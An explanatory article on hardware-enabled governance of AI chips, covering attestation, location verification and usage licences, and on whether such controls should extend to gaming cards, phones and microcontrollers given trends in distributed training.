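# Extending hardware-enabled governance from AI chips to all computing devices

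## What are hardware controls on AI chips, and what would it mean to put them in every device?

Hardware-enabled governance is the regulation of computing through functions built into the chips themselves. Rules about who may own a chip, or what they may do with it, usually depend on paperwork, inspections and the honesty of buyers. The chip itself can help enforce these rules by supplying evidence of where it is or what it has computed, or by shutting down when nobody has authorised it to continue. Such a function is called a hardware-enabled mechanism, whether it is in the chip or in its firmware (the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system). *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, uses the term for changes to the design of AI hardware, as distinct from controls on its movement.

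Almost all of the proposals concern AI accelerators, the data-centre chips built to train and run AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. A frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. Universal control would be a much larger undertaking because it would require a hardware-enabled mechanism in every new programmable processor, whether the processor ends up in a gaming PC, a phone or a thermostat.

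The idea in its current form goes back to two reports. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the policy research institute, developed specific mechanisms, including an expiring licence and a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The US Commerce Department had already asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that might qualify a product for an exemption from export limits, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts. The request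 was part of the October 2023 rules that tightened limits on chip exports to China.

### One chip, from power-on to a signed report

The proposals build on security features that data-centre chips already have. An H100, for example, relies on digital signatures throughout its startup sequence. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key, which is kept secret, to sign a file, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone changes even one bit of the file or signs it with the wrong private key.

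At the factory, the manufacturer first blows microscopic fuses on the chip in a pattern that records secret key material, and nobody can restore them. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the server powers on, the first code to run comes from read-only memory, which no update can change. In a process called secure boot, that code loads the first piece of firmware and checks its signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up the chain. The component and secret key at the bottom of the chain are the root of trust, so an attacker who controls them can make every later check pass.

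Remote attestation is a signed report that a remote party, such as a cloud customer, can use to check whether the chip is genuine and running the right software. The customer sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of each piece of firmware it has loaded, combines the fingerprints with the random number, and signs the result with its factory key or a key derived from it. The customer checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one just sent (so that nobody can replay an old report), and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), on the H100 a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor does the checking. This is a walled-off part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from its owner.

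After these checks, the customer knows that a real H100 is running a known version of Nvidia's firmware. The report doesn't show which country the chip is in, who is using it, or what computations it has run.

### Three proposed functions

Location verification would help establish which country a chip is in. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means that the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it is not in China. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a congested network or a deliberate pause can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The main purpose is to catch smuggling. Epoch AI estimates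 that chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s entered China illegally through the end of 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, points out that honest owners could also use location reports to show that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers, at less cost than the present paperwork.

Workload attestation would cover what the chip has computed. An AI developer might show a regulator that a training run stayed below a compute threshold (the amount of computing power above which a rule applies), that a particular safety test was run and gave a particular result, or that a prohibited dataset was not used. A trusted execution environment could provide evidence for the claim while keeping the code, the data and the finished model private. Attesting to a workload is much harder than reporting firmware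 versions. Frontier training spreads one job over thousands of chips, and Ansari, citing an earlier design paper, reports that the protected mode on Nvidia's accelerators did not yet extend to jobs on several chips at once. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would add this, so newer products may already support it.

A usage licence is a signed permission that expires, after which the chip slows down or stops. It can expire on a set date or after a set amount of work. In the metered version that CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations. In offline licensing, the chip checks the licence itself without a live connection, although the owner still has to get new licences. RAND's design, as Ansari summarises it, would limit an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

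Location verification and workload attestation both produce evidence, which somebody must read before deciding whether to send an inspector, halt further sales or do nothing. A usage licence acts directly on the chip. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because a faulty report leads to a query, while a faulty licence check leaves the owner with a chip that does not work. Verification can easily become enforcement, though. Ansari cites a proposal for "region locking", in which a chip loses functions if nobody can confirm its location, and CNAS would let a regulator use licences against owners who refuse a legally required verification. Secure boot is an old form of enforcement that prevents unsigned firmware from running.

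### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose (seven monitor, six verify, seven enforce) and rates each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" means engineering remains but no basic research, "requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" is the lowest rating. Eight mechanisms are rated currently deployable in at least one version, and none of them needs anything new inside a chip. They include cloud billing records, electricity metering, site inspections and export controls. The mechanisms built into the chip are rated lower.

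| Function | What products already contain | Ansari's rating for governance use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation of firmware | Fused keys, secure boot and signed reports on the H100 | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D against a state with physical access |
| Location verification | A trusted execution environment on the H100 that could sign the replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
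| Workload attestation | Trusted execution environments that protect customers' code and data | Requires R&D |
| Usage licence | Paid feature unlocking, such as Intel On Demand | Requires R&D when the hardware enforces it |

These ratings come from one author's reading of the literature, in an April 2026 preprint. Ansari ran no tests and took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. The sources disagree quite a lot about licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) holds that a firmware update could add a basic offline licence within a year to existing chips that have certain fairly common security features. CNAS also thought early licences could arrive by firmware update, but estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

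Whether existing technology is enough depends mostly on whom the licence has to stop. A government laboratory that can take the chip apart is harder to stop than a company that wants to avoid paperwork. Commercial security features mostly protect cloud tenants from each other and from the operator's software. According to a RAND passage that Ansari quotes, the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". So the claim that the necessary technology already exists is true of the components, but much less true of a control that has to work against the person holding the chip.

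### The versions already in ordinary devices

Many people already own devices with the same kinds of components that hardware controls on AI chips would use, and CNAS draws on this in its argument. Its examples include the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms prevent the installation of unauthorised applications, and the trusted platform module, a small security component in PCs that stores keys and records what software the machine has loaded. Some multiplayer games use the module to keep out cheats. Games consoles have similar controls and normally run only software that their maker has signed.

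These controls serve different parties. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, protects the owner's data and makes a stolen phone less useful, and CNAS cites it as a design that puts the customer first. The iPhone also blocks unapproved applications, which protects its owner from malware but gives Apple control over what the owner may install. Anti-cheat checks serve the game's publisher and the other players, sometimes against the wishes of the device's user. The console's signature check mainly protects its maker and the studios from copying. Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres for signs of compromise, so it is both owner and verifier.

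Governance would add a regulator to the list. A buyer who dislikes Apple's rules can choose another phone, but nobody could avoid a universal control, because every new processor would carry it. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip was an earlier chip that served the state. Its built-in back door let officials read private data, and CNAS itself cites it as the design to avoid.

### The scope ladder

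There are intermediate steps between the present proposals and universal control, and an argument that is sound for one step can fail for the next. Four levels of coverage are enough to distinguish these steps.

| Level | What it covers | Rough number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Exported accelerators | Data-centre AI chips sold abroad under export controls | No direct count; at most about 28% of AI computing power since 2022 |
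| All data-centre accelerators | The same chips wherever they are, including at home | About 20 million shipped by the end of 2025 |
| High-end consumer chips | Gaming graphics cards and the fastest PC and phone processors | Tens of millions of graphics cards a year, plus the top slice of PCs and phones |
| Every programmable processor | All PCs and phones, and the microcontrollers in appliances, cars and toys | Tens of billions a year, nearly all of them microcontrollers |

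The Chip Security Act, a US Senate bill, applies at the narrowest level, exported accelerators. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that it would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States, which leaves the 28% in the table. That figure is an upper bound on the exported share because it includes the roughly 10% in China, some of which comes from chips that China made for itself. It is also a share of computing power, which may differ from the share of chips.

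The figure of 20 million for all data-centre accelerators is firmer. It comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), starts between 2022 and 2024 depending on the company, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of the database's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. The number has certainly grown since, because the computing power the industry adds each quarter has been doubling roughly every nine months.

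A second figure of 20 million is easy to confuse with it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold by the end of 2025 equaled about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Epoch calculates these H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation accelerators, for example, count as 2.3 million. The two totals happen to be close because of the mix of older and newer chips.

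CNAS's 2024 proposals cover only data-centre accelerators, though CNAS allows that "some limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs may be useful" if those products come under export control. By then the Commerce Department had begun requiring notification for exports of some consumer chips with AI-relevant capabilities.

The table's figures for consumer chips and microcontrollers are only order-of magnitude estimates, with far less support than Epoch's figures for accelerators. Manufacturers sell hundreds of millions of PCs and more than a billion phones a year. A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip and often costs well under a dollar. Factories make tens of billions of them a year, at least a thousand times the total number of accelerators in Epoch's record.

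Microcontrollers are numerous, but each has very little computing power. An H100 can perform about two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. A modest microcontroller performs perhaps a hundred million simple operations a second, so it would take about twenty million of them to match one H100, even in theory. On those assumptions, 20 billion microcontrollers have the computing power of around a thousand H100s, or a small data centre.

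## Why extend controls to ordinary devices, and why do most proposals exempt them?

If all the microcontrollers made in a year add up to one small data centre, nobody can justify controlling them by the computing power they hold today. The case for extending controls to ordinary devices is mostly about the future, and it rests on three premises:

1. The amount of computation needed to build a dangerous AI system keeps falling.
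2. Developers can spread a training run over many small machines in different places.
3. Regulators cannot find small machines from the outside.

If all three hold, a rule that covers only large clusters of accelerators will eventually miss a dangerous training run. The only place left for a control would then be inside the machines themselves.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, on past trends, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. If this continued, they write, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, may on its own have cut the requirement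 by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that governments should monitor consumer computers. They doubt that it is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". Their draft treaty would instead restrict research into more efficient training, so that the computing power needed for training stops falling. Someone can therefore accept the first premise, and be very worried by it, without supporting controls in every laptop.

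### Why small sites are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine what it would take to enforce an international limit on AI training. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They then ask which task fails first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

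As facilities get smaller, monitoring the known ones still works fairly well, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power to a building as a last resort. Tracking new chips also still works, since so few companies can make them. Finding hidden chips gets harder, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out.

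| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What an observer would see | Data centres of similar size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 above this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 above this size |
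| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size |

Satellites can still find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

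Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. But they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. The general finding that smaller sites are harder to detect is more certain than the exact threshold, because it follows from the buildings and cooling equipment involved.

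Koopmanschap and Barten study only AI accelerators and leave to further research whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Judging by their figures, such use would be hard to detect. If a top gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's speed, 500 of them have the combined speed of 100 H100s. Spread over 500 homes, the cards would share no building or cooling system and cause no unusual electricity bill.

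Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about monitoring known chips partly because they consider only accelerators, and exclude general-purpose and older chips, which lack built-in security. If the rules extended to those chips and each chip enforced them on its own, nobody would have to find the chips, but someone would have to secure them. Extending the rules would also do nothing about devices that people already own.

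### Bostrom's argument for controls that reach everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more general reason not to exempt anyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he suggests that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated if preventive policing and global governance are limited and people have many different motives. One of his examples is a set of do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

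Deterrence isn't enough in that situation, because a few people might still use the tools, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the harm. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. The same reasoning applies to processors if one home computer is enough to build a catastrophic AI system. A rule that covered every data centre but exempted home computers would then not prevent someone from building one.

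The hypothesis is conditional, though, and Bostrom does not claim in the paper that our world is vulnerable. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning around unlikely extremes makes bad policy, just as extreme cases make bad law.

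For AI, researchers have measured half of the series that Hanson asks for, the fall in the computation needed for a given capability. They have no comparable measurement of how much harm a person can do with that capability, and the case for universal control needs both. Even with both, a government would still have to show that controls in processors were a better form of prevention than, say, controls on the laboratory materials needed for a biological weapon.

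### The case for exempting ordinary devices

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, treats the exemption as a safeguard. According to a summary from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the first of its five principles is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance. This is meant to limit the damage that badly designed rules could do to privacy and to keep them from concentrating power.

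Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all advanced chips, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulators could therefore cover the hardware used for the largest AI systems while exempting nearly every other chip. Extending controls to all computing devices would give up this advantage.

The report also names four properties that make large-scale computing power a good target for regulation. It is detectable, its owners can exclude others from using it, regulators can measure it, and a few companies dominate its supply. Ordinary devices have these properties to a much smaller degree. A phone is easy to count when it leaves the factory, but it is hard to find afterwards and its owner can lend it to anyone. Another of the five principles is to review periodically which technologies the rules cover, so the exemption need not be permanent.

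Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the most detailed argument for exempting consumer graphics cards. For data centres, they propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks or enforces rules, a design known as FlexHEG. They would exempt gaming cards even though they say that Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, and may be better value.

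Supporters of exempting consumer cards also argue that intelligence agencies and inspectors would probably notice if a state or a large company began using the cards on a large scale. They say there are too few cards for a secret stockpile to match the computing power used for frontier AI, and that the larger the share one buyer took, the more obvious the purchases would be. They add that governments could not practically recall the cards already sold, so new restrictions would do little to stop a malicious user, who could use an old card, while burdening every other buyer.

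The claim about stocks is weaker than it first appears. If manufacturers sell 30 million graphics cards in a year and the average card has a twentieth of an H100's speed, the cards together equal 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest data centres of the time at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. On these rough assumptions, one year's graphics cards have five times as much computing power as the largest data centre.

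The exemption depends on the cards belonging to millions of different people. A company that tried to buy a fifth of them would attract attention, but a project could use that many without buying any if it persuaded their owners to contribute idle computing time.

### How long would a gaming card need?

Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds for training new models, which help show what this computing power could do. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. They would also require owners to put any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

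The time needed to reach a threshold is:

**time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, meaning that chips sustain half their peak speed in practice, and call this realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s, each with a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, would then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, which agrees with their figure. Reaching the prohibited threshold would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

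For ordinary hardware, assume that a top gaming card performs 2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second and that an ordinary laptop performs 5 × 10¹². With the same 50% utilisation, the results are:

| Hardware | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 100 gaming cards | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| One ordinary laptop | 127 years | 12,700 years |
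| 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic | 7.3 days | 2 years |

Switching the gaming cards to 8-bit arithmetic might halve their training times, but most other complications lengthen them. An efficient model trained with 10²⁴ operations has about 90 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes in total. A large gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so just holding the model would take about 45 cards. The estimate of 317 years for a single card is therefore too low.

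A hundred gaming cards working together efficiently could reach the monitored threshold in under two weeks. Their combined speed would be about 20 H100-equivalents, which is more than the draft treaty allows outside a monitored facility. Although the treaty leaves a single gaming PC alone, it has no general exemption for consumer cards and covers a hundred PCs that train a model together. Enforcers might struggle to find them, however.

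One gaming card performs about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, or 1/317 of the prohibition threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would fit within one card's yearly output in a little over five years, and within a laptop's in nearly nine. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about nine years to come within the card's yearly output and about 13 to come within the laptop's. These estimates ignore faster hardware, which would shorten the times, and memory limits, which would lengthen them.

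Such extrapolations soon become implausible. After 18 years, the same calculation puts the 10²⁴ model on a microcontroller, which may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. The first premise gives a serious reason to consider training controls for gaming cards, a weaker reason to consider them for laptops, and almost no reason to put them in thermostats.

A model that crosses the threshold is not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin for progress. The threshold is a cautious guess about where risk might begin, and nobody has shown that a catastrophic system will ever fit on one card.

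### How far has distributed training come?

A large number of cards can replace a data centre only if they work together over ordinary internet connections. Chips that train a model normally exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second without special techniques.

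Researchers have greatly reduced the problem by having participants exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, one such method, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the participants combine their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500, with only a small loss of quality in the original experiments. Other methods compress the changes before sending them, or send them during the next round of training.

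The results so far reach well into the range that Scher and colleagues would regulate. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, a later model trained over the internet, took 4.8 × 10²³, nearly half the threshold for prohibition. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that participants in Covenant-72B's training compressed their updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss and spent 94.5% of the time computing. The finished model matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

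This is good evidence that training can leave the data centre, but weaker evidence that it can move to ordinary devices, because a participant in a distributed run may be a rack of accelerators. Rahman concludes from simulations that small sites with data-centre chips could together exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. In response, he recommends chip registries, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, none of which requires a control in consumer devices.

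Large companies have a different reason to spread out their training, which is that it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control. Community training would be harder to detect and shut down than a dozen huge sites, so it is the kind that could make ordinary devices matter.

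A few projects have begun to adapt training to small machines. The company Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters through a volunteer network. It works on methods that divide the model among participants, so that a card with little memory only has to hold part of it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) considers a scenario in which training could be broken into pieces that suit consumer hardware, which would let networks of small actors train capable models without central infrastructure. This may not be possible, because a method that works for a few billion parameters may lose too much quality at a larger size.

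Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight wasted about a third of the computation. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a centralised one. Ten thousand gaming cards at 50% utilisation would then take about 70 days to match a centralised run of 10²⁴ operations, or 19 years to match one of 10²⁶. These estimates assume that the cards can split up a model too large for any one of them, and doing so would add still more time.

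The largest volunteer computing project so far suggests how much computing power people might contribute. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Even if five-sixths of them were wasted, the rest would exceed the draft treaty's prohibited threshold by a factor of three. However, an AI project might not attract as many volunteers, and protein simulations need far less communication between machines than AI training does.

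In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest frontier models. Internet training was growing 20-fold a year and frontier training fivefold, so internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doubts that they will. It expects bandwidth to be manageable, but thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power to catch up this decade.

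Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a very powerful model, by the standards of its time, on a large number of home computers. This is a strong claim for a field that grows so fast, but it is plausible because data centres will keep improving too, and home computers may never catch up with them. Home computers could still reach a fixed threshold such as 10²⁴. Ansari treats a decline in detectability, possibly within a decade, as the strongest argument against compute governance.

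### Does it matter if defenders stay ahead?

Whether to extend the controls depends heavily on whether an AI system's danger is absolute or relative to the most capable systems of the time. Aarne and Petrie think it is mostly relative. The algorithms that make a small training run more capable usually make a large one more capable too, so organisations with the most computing power should keep their lead. They could use their better systems to find software flaws, detect attacks and develop countermeasures before small groups catch up. On this view, regulators only need to govern the most capable systems at any given time, and can let a given level of capability spread once the leading systems have moved past it.

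Scher and colleagues disagree because some technologies may favour the attacker so strongly that a better-equipped defender still loses. They give biological weapons as a possible example. Defenders might also eventually be able to secure all critical software, but only after a period in which AI systems can already attack it. In either case, a capability can be dangerous on a home computer even when data centres have much better systems.

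The defenders' argument seems strongest in cybersecurity, because one patch can protect millions of machines. It is weaker in biology. A better model may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients, and a lead in computing power does not remove those delays.

The exemption also depends on who can obtain trained models, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. A laptop that would need more than a century to train a model with nine billion parameters can run a compressed copy at roughly reading speed. Aarne and Petrie accept that consumer cards will give malicious users enough power to run models and fine-tune them (adjust them with a little more training). They expect this to be tolerable if the developers of powerful models keep the weights (the trained parameters) secure.

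However, many developers publish their weights. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using the large models already released, and their treaty would restrict only substantial further training. They also warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures. The risk of people running such a model is a stronger reason to worry about ordinary devices than the risk of home training, because it requires no advance in distributed training. It is also a reason to prevent the model's release, since controls in new devices would arrive after the files had spread.

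Aarne and Petrie write that if small amounts of computing power became a serious threat, adding a version of FlexHEG to the most powerful consumer chips might seem attractive. But uncontrolled cards would still be in circulation, and most FlexHEG mechanisms would suit consumer chips poorly. Aarne and Petrie would instead rely on police and intelligence agencies equipped with better AI. They also suggest the cheaper measure of encouraging manufacturers to make most consumer AI chips as restrictive as games consoles, which a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking could do. People who needed an unrestricted card could still buy one, but assembling thousands of them into a cluster would cost more.

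## Which of the mechanisms would work on an ordinary processor?

Aarne and Petrie think most of their mechanisms would suit consumer chips poorly. That view needs testing one mechanism at a time, because each relies on a different feature of data centres. Location checks need a fast, steady network connection. Workload attestation needs long jobs that somebody can describe, and bandwidth limits need special links between chips that everyday work does not use. Gaming PCs, phones and microcontrollers each lack some of these features.

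### Location verification

The reply time limits how far away a chip can be, but the limit depends on the assumed signal speed:

**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

The 1,500-kilometre limit in the earlier Frankfurt example, for a 10-millisecond reply, assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed (200,000 kilometres a second), which cuts the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. If a regulator uses this tighter limit, someone could get around it with a radio link, which carries signals faster than fibre. No signal can beat the vacuum limit, but using it would mean that chips in a permitted area often failed to prove that they were there. This could happen in more than half of cases, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

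Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. In 356 milliseconds, a signal at fibre speed could travel 35,600 kilometres each way. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so this measurement would not rule out any location.

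These problems are manageable for an accelerator, which stays in one building with a good connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. It estimates the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check works only after the owner has installed and connected the chip, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a cloud GPU in which the timings ruled out 9 of 11 false locations and accepted the true one.

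A determined owner could still lease a private fibre line, which carries replies faster than the public internet and can make a chip look closer than it is. IAPS suggests countering this with a registry of where each chip should be and more servers near the places of concern.

A phone on a mobile network is much harder to locate. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) simulated location checks over an ordinary 5G connection and found that honest replies took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, even the fastest reply could have come from up to 2,700 kilometres away, so a phone that answers a server in Tokyo could be in Beijing. Most of the delay was unrelated to distance. The network lets a phone transmit only at set times, which came every 10 milliseconds in the simulation.

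This waiting time can also hide a relay, in which someone forwards a distant device's traffic through a permitted place. Each 100 kilometres of fibre adds a millisecond to the round trip. The server would detect this delay on a steady connection, but on ordinary 5G a reply that is a few milliseconds late often still goes out in the same transmission slot. In the simulation, the server rejected only 0.4% of replies relayed over 1,000 kilometres, and did not reject all of them until the distance reached 2,000 kilometres.

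Rajaraman and colleagues found that a low-delay form of 5G could expose every reply relayed over 300 kilometres. The method would need a radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G cell at each approved site, so they propose it for data centres and exclude consumer graphics cards in homes. All these results come from simulations of a single device on an otherwise empty cell, and real networks may do better or worse.

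Home broadband is usually faster than this, but Wi-Fi and a busy router add delays that vary from minute to minute. An undated implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 test messages and using the fastest reply. This removes the effect of brief delays, but not of a permanently slow connection. The plan also requires owners to open their firewalls to the test messages, which most households would find a nuisance, although it is routine for a data centre's engineers.

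Many people also use a VPN, which sends their traffic through another server. The longer route delays replies, which can stop a device from proving its true location, though it cannot make a distant device look close. IAPS proposes that if a reply takes too long, the regulator should treat the chip as possibly being in a restricted country. This rule is sensible for accelerators, because their owners can fix the connection. Applied to home devices, it would put people under suspicion for having poor broadband or using a VPN for privacy.

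The number of devices makes this worse. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 fails. With a billion phones and one check a day, a million honest phones would fail every day. Permanently disabling a chip after a single failure would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, even on the low-delay network. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore flag a chip only if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks, which would happen to an honest chip by chance in about one of every million 1,000-check periods. A billion phones would still produce about 1,000 false flags per period, and probably far more, because the estimate assumes that failures are independent, whereas a phone whose owner moves to a house with a bad signal may fail every day.

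Phones have better ways to determine their location. Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, and a mobile operator can usually place a phone in a city to within 500 metres. Both work well when the owner cooperates, but researchers have faked satellite signals with equipment costing about $200. Microcontrollers often have no network connection, so a server cannot time their replies to check their location.

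A location check on a laptop would also have no clear purpose. An exported accelerator has an approved destination, but manufacturers sell laptops and phones almost everywhere, and people carry them across borders.

### Workload attestation

The idea of checking what a chip has computed goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google's DeepMind. Shavit's scheme works in four steps:

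1. While a model is training, the chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory, computes a fingerprint of the snapshot, and stores it or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the code, the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model.
3. The inspector picks a sample of chips and asks the developer to show where each fingerprint belongs in the transcript.
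4. The inspector repeats a short stretch of the training, from one intermediate version to the next, and checks that the result matches.

The inspector has to repeat only a small part of the run, but needs the developer's code and data to do it. Shavit therefore suggests using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such trusted infrastructure "a tall order" for rival governments. According to Ansari, Shavit left the design of a provably secure and efficient protocol to later researchers.

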